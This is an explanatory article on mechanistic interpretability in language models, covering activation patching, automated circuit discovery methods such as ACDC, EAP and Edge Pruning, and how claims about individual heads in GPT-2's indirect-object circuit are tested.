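# Testing what individual attention heads and MLPs compute inside a circuit

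## What does it mean to say what one component of a circuit computes?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers most often study attention heads and MLP layers, both explained below. A circuit is a small group of these parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Software can now do much of the work of finding a circuit. Working out what each part computes is a separate and harder task, because a claim about a part's function can be wrong even when everyone agrees that the part matters.

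### Tokens, heads and MLP layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token fits as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) writes the vector after one layer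 as h + a + f, where h is the old vector, a is the output of the attention heads, and f is the output of the MLP layer.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

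Elhage and colleagues showed that this procedure has two separable parts. The query and key matrices combine into a single matrix, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices combine into another, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. (In these two names, "circuit" means only a part of one head.) So "this head attends to John" describes only the QK part, and the head might copy the name, suppress it or do something else with it.

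Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. Each one multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the position's vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the standard test model in this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

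Every component adds its output to a common sum, the residual stream, so the input to a head in the tenth layer is the embedding plus a separate term from each earlier head and MLP. A researcher can alter one of those terms and leave the others alone. This justifies drawing the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that the edges can skip layers, since a term stays in the sum until something cancels it. But the model rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so the contributions are additive only up to that scaling.

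*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in this graph, picked out to locate how the model performs some task. A circuit can be as small as two heads. In an example from Rai and colleagues, two heads continue a repeated sequence, so that after "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D" a model predicts "urs". The first head writes, at the position of "urs", that the preceding token was "D". The second head, at the final "D", finds that record and raises the logit of "urs". The two heads are the nodes, and the record passed from the first to the second is the edge.

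Heads and MLPs are convenient units but may not be the natural ones. The earliest work on circuits used features as nodes, meaning human-readable properties of the input that a model encodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces the later shift to component outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that a single head often responds to several unrelated things. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that a task is usually just a set of prompts that a person chose to represent it. The claim that a head computes X therefore nearly always means that it computes X on those prompts.

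### One prompt and two ways to score it

The best-studied set of prompts concerns indirect object identification, or IOI. The running example is a sentence that opens with "When John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small predicts "John" as the next word. Mary, the subject, appears twice and John, the indirect object, appears once, so a simple rule gives the answer, which is to pick the name that does not repeat. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this task and found a circuit of 26 attention heads.

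Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by logit difference, which here is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". If the logits are 15 and 12, the difference is 3, which makes "John" about 20 times as probable as "Mary", because e³ is about 20. Over more than 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, a probability ratio of roughly 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average, with the rest spread over other words.

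Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference for two reasons. It is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next. It also suits the additive design of the model. If a component adds 1 to the logit difference, it does so regardless of what the other components contribute, whereas its effect on the probability of "John" depends heavily on what that probability was before.

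KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. It multiplies each token's probability under the original model by the logarithm of the ratio of its original probability to its new one, and sums the results over all tokens. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens and the original model gave John a probability of 0.6, Mary 0.1 and "the" 0.3. After a change to its internals, the model gives them 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. John is still six times as probable as Mary, so the logit difference between them is unchanged. But the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.65), or about 0.25, compared with zero for identical distributions. Whether this change matters depends on the question, since a researcher studying how the model chooses between John and Mary may not care about "the".

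### Swapping one activation

Activation patching measures how much a component contributes to such a score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the prompt above, and the researcher saves every component's output. The corrupted run uses a prompt that differs in one respect: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", for which the right answer is "Mary". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that head as usual.

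In an invented example, the John-minus-Mary logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises it to −1.4. This restores 2.1 of the 7 points separating the two runs, a patching effect of 0.3. Repeating this for all 144 heads maps where the model handles the difference between the prompts. Patching can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions do not always give the same result.

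The map depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here are in English, mention a store, and call for a name at the end, so patching between them misses any component that deals only with those shared features. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts.

### Importance, information and function

Patching tests a component's importance, meaning whether it matters for the behaviour. Importance is easy to confuse with the information the component's output carries about the prompt, and with the function the component applies to its input to produce that output.

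Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these. They studied four heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, which they named S-Inhibition Heads because they reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. When they replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the two people had traded roles, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. This is clear evidence that the four heads are important.

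The four heads might have been passing on the name itself ("avoid Mary") or a position in the sentence ("avoid the second of the two names at the start"). Trading the roles changes both, so either account predicts the collapse. Wang and colleagues therefore built prompts that changed the name and the position separately. The table adapts their design to the running example. In every row, the model processes the original prompt, and only the four heads' outputs come from the sentence on the left.

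| Prompt supplying the four heads' outputs | Place of the repeated name | Identity of the repeated name | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … John gave | original | swapped | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | swapped | original | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | swapped | unrelated | −1.96 |
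| John and Mary … John gave | swapped | swapped | −3.16 |

The heads carry both place and identity, and place has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues found that a sum of two terms fits the six numbers well, with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The place term adds 2.31 points when the place is the original and subtracts 2.31 when it is swapped. The identity term adds or subtracts 0.99 points in the same way, and is zero for an unrelated name. "Avoid Mary" would have been a natural guess from the importance result, but it would have missed the effect of place.

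The six numbers fit two accounts of what the four heads compute. The four heads might themselves compare the names and work out where Mary first appeared. Or earlier heads might do the comparing and leave the result at the second "Mary", and the four heads might copy it to the end of the sentence. Both accounts put the same information in the output, but other evidence favours the second. The four heads attend mostly to the second occurrence of the repeated name and do not attend directly to the first, so they can hardly be reading the first one's position directly. And when Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in a set of earlier heads instead, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the four heads.

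Even so, they said they did not fully know what the place signal is. It seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the name. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the occurrences, the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after). They also said they still did not understand why the four heads attend where they do.

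Other work separates at least some of these questions. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has one track for finding which components matter and another for finding where a model holds a particular variable. *S^3martCirc* (2026) notes that most optimisation-based methods for finding circuits model which components matter but not how they contribute.

### Describing a role from its causes or its effects

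Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between describing what makes a component active and describing what happens once it is active. They recommend including both in an account of the component's function.

The usual way to find what causes a component to respond is to collect inputs on which it responds strongly and look for what they share. For a head, the attention pattern provides similar evidence. This evidence is correlational, and people easily read patterns into it. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in a model's activation space, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Attention patterns can also mislead in another way. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that in models that process images along with text, some heads attend heavily to image tokens without carrying any content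 that the task needs.

The quickest tool for studying a component's effects is the logit lens. A transformer produces its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix called the unembedding. The logit lens applies that matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, or to the output of one head, and lists the tokens that score highest. If a head's output at the end of the IOI prompt puts "John" at the top, the head is pushing the prediction towards "John". The method does not always work. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

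The logit lens also captures only a component's direct effect on the output, which is the part that doesn't pass through later components. It therefore misses much of what the four heads in the table do, because they work largely by changing where later heads attend. Detecting these indirect effects requires an intervention, such as patching, that lets the later components respond.

The evidence about these heads' inputs and outputs supports a fairly specific description: when a name repeats, the heads read the location of its first occurrence from the position of the second and copy it to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to that location. Sharkey and colleagues would still call this a hypothesis until it has correctly predicted something new, and they complain that the field has too often treated such descriptions as conclusions.

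## What did Conmy and colleagues automate, and what did they leave to the researcher?

Wang and colleagues found the S-Inhibition Heads by hand, patching one part of the model after another and working back from the output. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated most of that search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). ACDC returns the connections that matter for a behaviour, but leaves the researcher to work out what the connected components compute.

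### The workflow

Conmy and colleagues described a procedure that several earlier projects had used to find circuits. Their running example comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model gives higher probability to numbers above 17, such as "18" or "19", and researchers call the task Greater-Than.

The researcher first chooses a behaviour, prompts and a metric. For Greater-Than, the metric is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. The researcher also needs corrupted prompts that do not elicit the behaviour. Hanna, Liu and Variengien used sentences whose first year ends in "01", which do not require the model to avoid low numbers.

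Next the researcher decides how finely to divide the model. Heads and MLP layers are the usual units, but a graph can also have separate nodes for individual neurons or for each token position. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

ACDC automates only the third step, a long series of patching experiments that removes every component and connection the behaviour doesn't need. Researchers then repeat the process with different prompts or a finer graph until they are satisfied with their explanation of the parts.

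### The algorithm, line by line

ACDC takes as input the model's graph G, a set of prompts, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a threshold τ (tau).

1. Let H, the working circuit, be the whole graph.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node, v, and go through the nodes that feed into it, starting with those in the latest layers.
4. For each such node w, temporarily remove the edge from w to v and measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's.
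5. If the removal raises the KL divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. After the last node, return H.

In symbols, ACDC drops an edge when D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts and H_new is the circuit without that edge.

To remove the edge from w to v, ACDC patches it by replacing only w's term in the sum that v reads with the term w produces on the corrupted prompt. Other components that read from w still receive its ordinary value. Each John and Mary prompt was paired with a corrupted prompt that used three different names so that none repeated (Alice and Bob go to the store, and Charlie gives the milk).

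Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.05 and the vocabulary is the three words from earlier. The full model gives John a probability of 0.6, Mary 0.1 and "the" 0.3. ACDC has already removed some edges, and the current circuit gives 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33, for a KL divergence of 0.005. When ACDC next patches the edge from a head in layer 7 to a head in layer 9, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35, and the divergence rises to 0.023. That rise of about 0.017 is below the threshold, so ACDC removes the edge. If the probabilities had instead moved to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, the divergence would have risen by 0.162 and ACDC would have kept the edge.

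The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each did 0.04 of damage would add up to 4. Working backwards from the output saves effort because once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can't affect the prediction, and ACDC removes them too. The order can also change which circuit ACDC finds. In one set of experiments on a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they went through the heads of a layer in increasing rather than decreasing order.

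Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to logit difference because a search using logit difference can find circuits that score higher than the full model and so misdescribe it. Some of the circuits they found for the John and Mary task had logit differences above 15, while the full model's was about 4.

### What each removal tests

Each pass through step 5 tests the hypothesis that one connection does not matter, meaning that on these prompts v could receive w's corrupted output instead of w's real output and the predictions would hardly change. A large rise in KL divergence refutes this hypothesis.

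But refuting this hypothesis doesn't show what w sends or what v does with it. For example, ACDC recovered some of the S-Inhibition Heads, but we can't tell from this whether they pass on the repeated name or its position. The Alice, Bob and Charlie prompts change the names and also remove the repetition, so patching does damage in either case, and ACDC keeps the edge. Wang and colleagues needed several kinds of altered prompt to tell name from position, whereas ACDC uses a single kind of corruption throughout a run. Conmy and colleagues suggested that future work could automatically vary the corrupted prompts to learn what different parts of a circuit do.

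Earlier researchers had found that one head in a small model that completes Python documentation does two jobs, each at a different token position. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a graph with one node per head, because a graph with a separate node for each head at each position would have been much slower to search. They acknowledged that nobody could have inferred the two jobs from ACDC's output alone.

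Step 5 tests whether a connection matters given everything already removed, so dropping an edge does not prove that the model doesn't use it. Suppose a component outputs 1 if either of two heads is active, and both are. When ACDC patches the first head's edge with a zero, the output stays the same because the second head is enough, so ACDC drops the edge. Patching the second edge then changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that one. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer like this, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs.

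Conmy and colleagues' section on explaining the components is one paragraph long. They write that once ACDC has isolated a subgraph, the researcher can form and test hypotheses about the function of each node, and they call automating this "an exciting further research direction". In an appendix, they compare ACDC with causal scrubbing, a method for testing detailed hypotheses about the information in each node. ACDC uses the same test but applies it to a very restricted class of hypotheses, in which a path through the model either matters or does not. They recommend ACDC for a coarse first search and causal scrubbing for testing an existing hypothesis.

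In an early application of ACDC, Mathwin and colleagues ran it on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small continues with "he". The resulting subgraph suggested that information about the name travels to the word "is", where two late heads pick it up. Using the subgraph as a guide to where to look, the researchers then examined ordinary runs of the model, confirmed that those two heads attend to "is", and did further patching along the proposed route.

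### How well it worked

In the headline result, on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in that circuit. But Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of them. This run used the probability difference as its metric instead of KL divergence.

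On the John and Mary task, an eight-minute run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Together, the nine could do the task. The run missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely. Lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398 added them, but it also added many heads that the manual analysis had not included.

To compare settings, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of the known circuit's edges that ACDC kept against the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They drew the curve pessimistically between the thresholds they tried, which lowers the scores somewhat.

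| Task | Metric | Area, patching from corrupted prompts | Area, patching with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary (IOI) | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| John and Mary (IOI) | logit difference | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Python documentation | logit difference | 0.97 | 0.93 |
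| Compiled model, proportion of x's | distance from right answer | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Compiled model, list reversal | distance from right answer | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The last two rows are awkward for the method. They cover tiny transformers produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights, so the correct circuit is known. ACDC did poorly on one and very badly on the other with corrupted prompts, which Conmy and colleagues generally preferred. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, but zeros worsened every KL-based result on the trained language models. For the corrupted runs on the compiled models, the researchers also had to scramble the signals that mark each token's position. Those signals were the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends on position alone.

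Conmy and colleagues warned that the "known" circuits in the trained models, which researchers found manually, probably contain some unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Their version of the John and Mary circuit has 1,041 edges because they connected every head in one group to every head in the next.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study by Makou and colleagues, gives a stronger reason not to infer function from a list of edges. They ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models, using the same copying task with common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits differed between word frequencies, as they would if they were specialised, but they also differed between repeated runs at the same frequency. Edges found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The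 researchers concluded that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. They did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components, so it could still exist there.

### Faster and more faithful searches

ACDC is now mainly of historical interest as a search method, although researchers still use it. Its main problem is the amount of compute it needs, because it runs the model again for every edge it tries. Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced these runs with an estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean values by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that value. EAP scores all edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

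EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. On the Python documentation model, the scores correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overstate the effects about twofold. Syed and colleagues therefore suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

EAP can miss important edges partly because it measures the gradient only at the clean value. If the metric is flat there but falls steeply closer to the corrupted value, an important edge scores close to zero. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) averaged the gradient over five inputs blended from the clean and corrupted prompts. This variant, EAP-IG, also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is always zero at the clean value. On several tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced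 the model's behaviour more closely than EAP's, even though both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits. Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap with a known circuit can't replace measuring faithfulness.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) gave every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values. They trained all these numbers together to keep the KL divergence low while pushing most of them to zero. They then compared the three methods on a varied set of John and Mary prompts, using circuits that left out 96.6% of the edges.

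| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

ACDC took more than five hours on 200 examples. EAP took 21 seconds, but its circuit's output diverged from the model's much more than ACDC's did, even though EAP had been better at matching manual circuits. Only Edge Pruning achieved a lower divergence than the 0.69 that choosing at random between the two names would give. Edge Pruning also recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, again with zeros as the replacement activations.

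Mueller and colleagues made a broader comparison in their 2025 benchmark, MIB, which scores circuits of many sizes by how closely they match the full model. EAP-IG did best on average, and EAP and a mask-training method were also competitive. The comparison left out ACDC but included exact patching of each edge separately, which wasn't always the best method. On the John and Mary task, exact patching had an error of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, while EAP-IG had errors of 0.03 and 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of its high error on Qwen-2.5. Another possible reason is that the effects of removing edges one at a time do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

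Later work has refined these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the prompts. Both teams matched or beat strong baselines on most of the tasks they entered. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) presents a system that learns from models with known circuits to predict the circuits of unseen models. However, *CircuitKIT* (2026), which packages many of these algorithms, warns that the choice between zeros, averages and corrupted values can reverse the methods' ranking.

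### The step that stayed manual

Like ACDC, all of these methods produce a set of edges or a score for each edge. Sharkey and colleagues, including Conmy, wrote in 2025 that ACDC and its successors do not automate describing what the components do. Researchers still rely on intuition to propose a component's function and then design custom experiments to check it, often over several rounds that never appear in the published paper.

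This had not changed much by 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis has typically taken several researchers a lot of time. *ADAG* (2026) notes that even after researchers have found and verified a circuit, understanding it still takes much work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) found that explanation still depends largely on human analysis, and they tested whether AI agents could do some of it.

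Better searches can even add to the backlog of components left to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, on logic puzzles such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.9 million that answered 79% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. They examined one small region of the circuit, conjectured what it does, and left the rest for future work.

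## How is a guess about a component turned into a claim that can be refuted?

The first guess about what a head in a circuit does usually comes from where it attends, which predictions its output favours, how it changes the model's scores, or what its weights would do to a given token. All of these can mislead, so the researcher has to make the guess specific enough for an experiment to prove it wrong. Wang and colleagues' study of the John and Mary task is still the standard example of this, although later work has corrected part of it.

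### Where the guesses come from

Researchers usually look at attention patterns first because a single run of the model gives them for every head. A head that attends mostly to "John" from the end of the sentence may be fetching the name, but the pattern reflects only the QK half of the head. GPT-2 small's two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, both counted from zero), attend to names much as its name-copying heads do, but they make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up an older criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that attention heatmaps help people build intuitions but often don't amount to testable claims.

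The logit lens lists the words that a head's output favours on a particular prompt. Even a clear list doesn't show where the top word came from or why the head favours it. The method also works less well for heads that write something other than words, such as a position in the sentence.

Researchers can also patch only a head's direct path to the output. If the logit difference changes, the head affects it directly. But a head can widen the gap between "John" and "Mary" by raising one name's logit or lowering the other's, and researchers can't tell which from the logit difference alone.

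Researchers can guess what a head does from its weights, without choosing any prompts. A head's OV matrix is the same for every input, so they can calculate what the head would write if it attended to any given token. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this into a general method called MAPS. They multiply the token embeddings by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, which gives a grid with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A high number in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" means that the head pushes the prediction towards "Paris" when it attends to "France".

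To test a head for a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva take a list of known pairs and count how often the capital is among the top-scoring tokens in the country's row. For GPT-2, they check the top ten tokens for most relations and only the top one for copying. If at least 15% of the pairs pass, they count the head as implementing the relation. When they have no relation in mind, they find the tokens that the head amplifies most, list what it maps them to, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. This found operations that few people would have thought to look for, such as extending time periods ("day" to "month", "month" to "year"). GPT-4o agreed with human judges 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed.

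Elhelo and Geva also tested their labels on running models. They gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether a head's output favoured "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with this behaviour at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for giving the last letter of a word. In Pythia 12B, deleting the heads with the highest scores for capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while deleting random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. However, deleting the heads with the highest scores for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") also cut accuracy on other tasks, from 92% to 63%. These experiments could delete up to 150 heads at a time, so they support the labels as a group more than the label on any single head.

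MAPS analyses only the OV matrix, so it can suggest what a head does with "France" but not when the head attends to it. It also misses any operation that a pair of single tokens can't express, including positional ones, and it finds less in the early layers.

### Writing the claim down

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should state the operation they think a component performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay about the same. Predictions about what stays the same are easy to forget, but they often distinguish two rival accounts.

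*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* adds that a falsifiable claim must concern a stable unit and have a clear criterion for failure, and finds that many current interpretations do not meet these requirements. Researchers can set the criterion before they see any results. Khan and colleagues required their AI agents to write down which results would support a hypothesis and which would refute it before running the experiment.

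A usable claim about a head therefore specifies the prompts the claim is meant to cover, the position where the head acts, and what the head reads, computes and passes on. The table puts Wang and colleagues' claims about two groups of heads into this form, using the running example in which Mary gives John the milk. For each claim, the last row gives one result that would count against it.

| Part of the claim | Name Mover Heads | S-Inhibition Heads |
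|---|---|---|
| Prompts | two-name sentences built from 15 templates | the same |
| Position where the heads act | the final "to" | the final "to" |
| What they read | the names earlier in the sentence | the second "Mary" |
| What they compute | a copy of the name they attend to | a copy of the record of which name repeated and where it first appeared |
| What they pass on | a higher logit for the copied name | a signal that turns the Name Movers' attention away from the first "Mary" |
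| A result that would refute the claim | they attend to "Mary" and still raise "John" | changing their output leaves the Name Movers' attention as it was |

A guess such as "this head implements copying" can be refuted once it predicts the effects of interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses that phrase to explain causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple description of a network is correct. Under this theory, changing something in the description must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the model. For example, if the Name Movers copy names, then making them attend to "Mary" should make the model favour "Mary".

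### The Name Mover Heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a single route through the model, to find the heads that directly affect the logits. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, stood out as helping the right answer. At the end of the sentence, these three put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name.

This suggested the hypothesis that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. The claim about copying can be refuted because it implies that on prompts where a head attends more to "Mary", its output should favour "Mary" more, even though that is the wrong answer.

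Wang and colleagues checked this on 500 samples. For each name, they compared the attention it received with the dot product of the head's output and the name's column in the unembedding matrix, which measures how far the output points towards that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81. A head that raised the logits of all names, because some name should come next, would not have shown this pattern.

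The comparison still relied on ordinary runs of the model, in which a head's output mixes information from every position it attends to. The team therefore did a second test that isolates a single token:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if all its attention were on that name.
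3. Apply the model's final normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for every token.
4. Count a success if the original name is among the five highest logits.

The head's copy score is its share of successes over 1,000 samples. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a name would land in the top five by luck about once in 10,000 tries. An average near 20% would therefore mean that some tendency to copy names is fairly common in this model, so comparing a head with other heads is more informative than comparing it with chance. Elhelo and Geva later also found that this tendency is common, using MAPS. It identified the known Name Movers in GPT-2 small and 25 other heads whose weights perform similar operations, which earlier analyses had not reported. Those heads may copy names on other tasks.

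A high copy score shows only that a head can copy names, while the patching result shows that the head's output matters on these prompts. Neither result explains why the heads copy "John" rather than "Mary", since they could copy either name.

### The S-Inhibition Heads

The Name Movers' preference for "John" could come from the key at "John" or from the query at the end of the sentence. The key can't encode which name will repeat, because a transformer like GPT-2 processes each token without information from later ones, and no name has repeated by that point. Wang and colleagues argued similarly and concluded that the preference probably comes from the query.

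They then looked for heads that affect the Name Movers through that query. They replaced each head's contribution to the query with the one it makes on a prompt with three unrelated names, and left its effects through other paths unchanged. For four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), this significantly reduced the logit difference.

The logit difference would also drop if the heads helped the Name Movers in some general way, such as by making them attend to names at all. So the team patched all four heads at once and measured the Name Movers' attention directly. Attention to the first "Mary" went up and attention to "John" went down. This result supports the name S-Inhibition, where S stands for the subject.

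In the altered prompts described earlier, changing either the repeated name or its position alone lowered the logit difference. This refutes two simpler claims, that the heads send only the name and that they send only its position.

Wang and colleagues used the same prompts to test the claim that the Name Movers copy. When the researchers swapped both the name and the place in the S-Inhibition Heads' output, the Name Movers attended to the first "Mary" instead of "John" and copied "Mary". This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the attention and the output changed with it.

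Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the position signal in the weights. They began with an existing measure of whether one head writes in directions that another head reads. It divides the size of the product of the two heads' matrices by the product of their sizes. On whole heads, pairs known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 pieces that each write along a single direction. One piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average piece when matched with Name Mover 9.9. The other three S-Inhibition Heads showed a similar pattern.

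A match between weights is only a guess about what the heads do, so Merullo and colleagues tested it on 200 prompts, half with the names in each order. They replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its best-matching direction and varied the vector's size and sign. At one end of the range, head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, regardless of which names they were. Random heads and other pieces of the same heads did not have this effect. The vector came from the weights and not from any prompt, so it could not have carried a particular name, which makes the result strong evidence that position alone can steer the Name Movers.

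Deleting the best-matching piece from one head at a time had a smaller effect. It usually reduced head 9.9's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, though deleting the piece from head 7.3 did little. The signal therefore seems to be spread over several heads or pieces.

### What the position signal refers to

Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, because lengthening the opening without changing that distance made almost no difference. But this change also preserved the order of the names, so the result is consistent with the signal encoding either distance or order.

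Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a component's output as a sum of a few directions, ideally with one readable meaning each. In layer 5, which contains one of the heads that supply the position signal, three of these directions noticeably affected the logit difference. They were active on repeated names, and which of them was active seemed to depend on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

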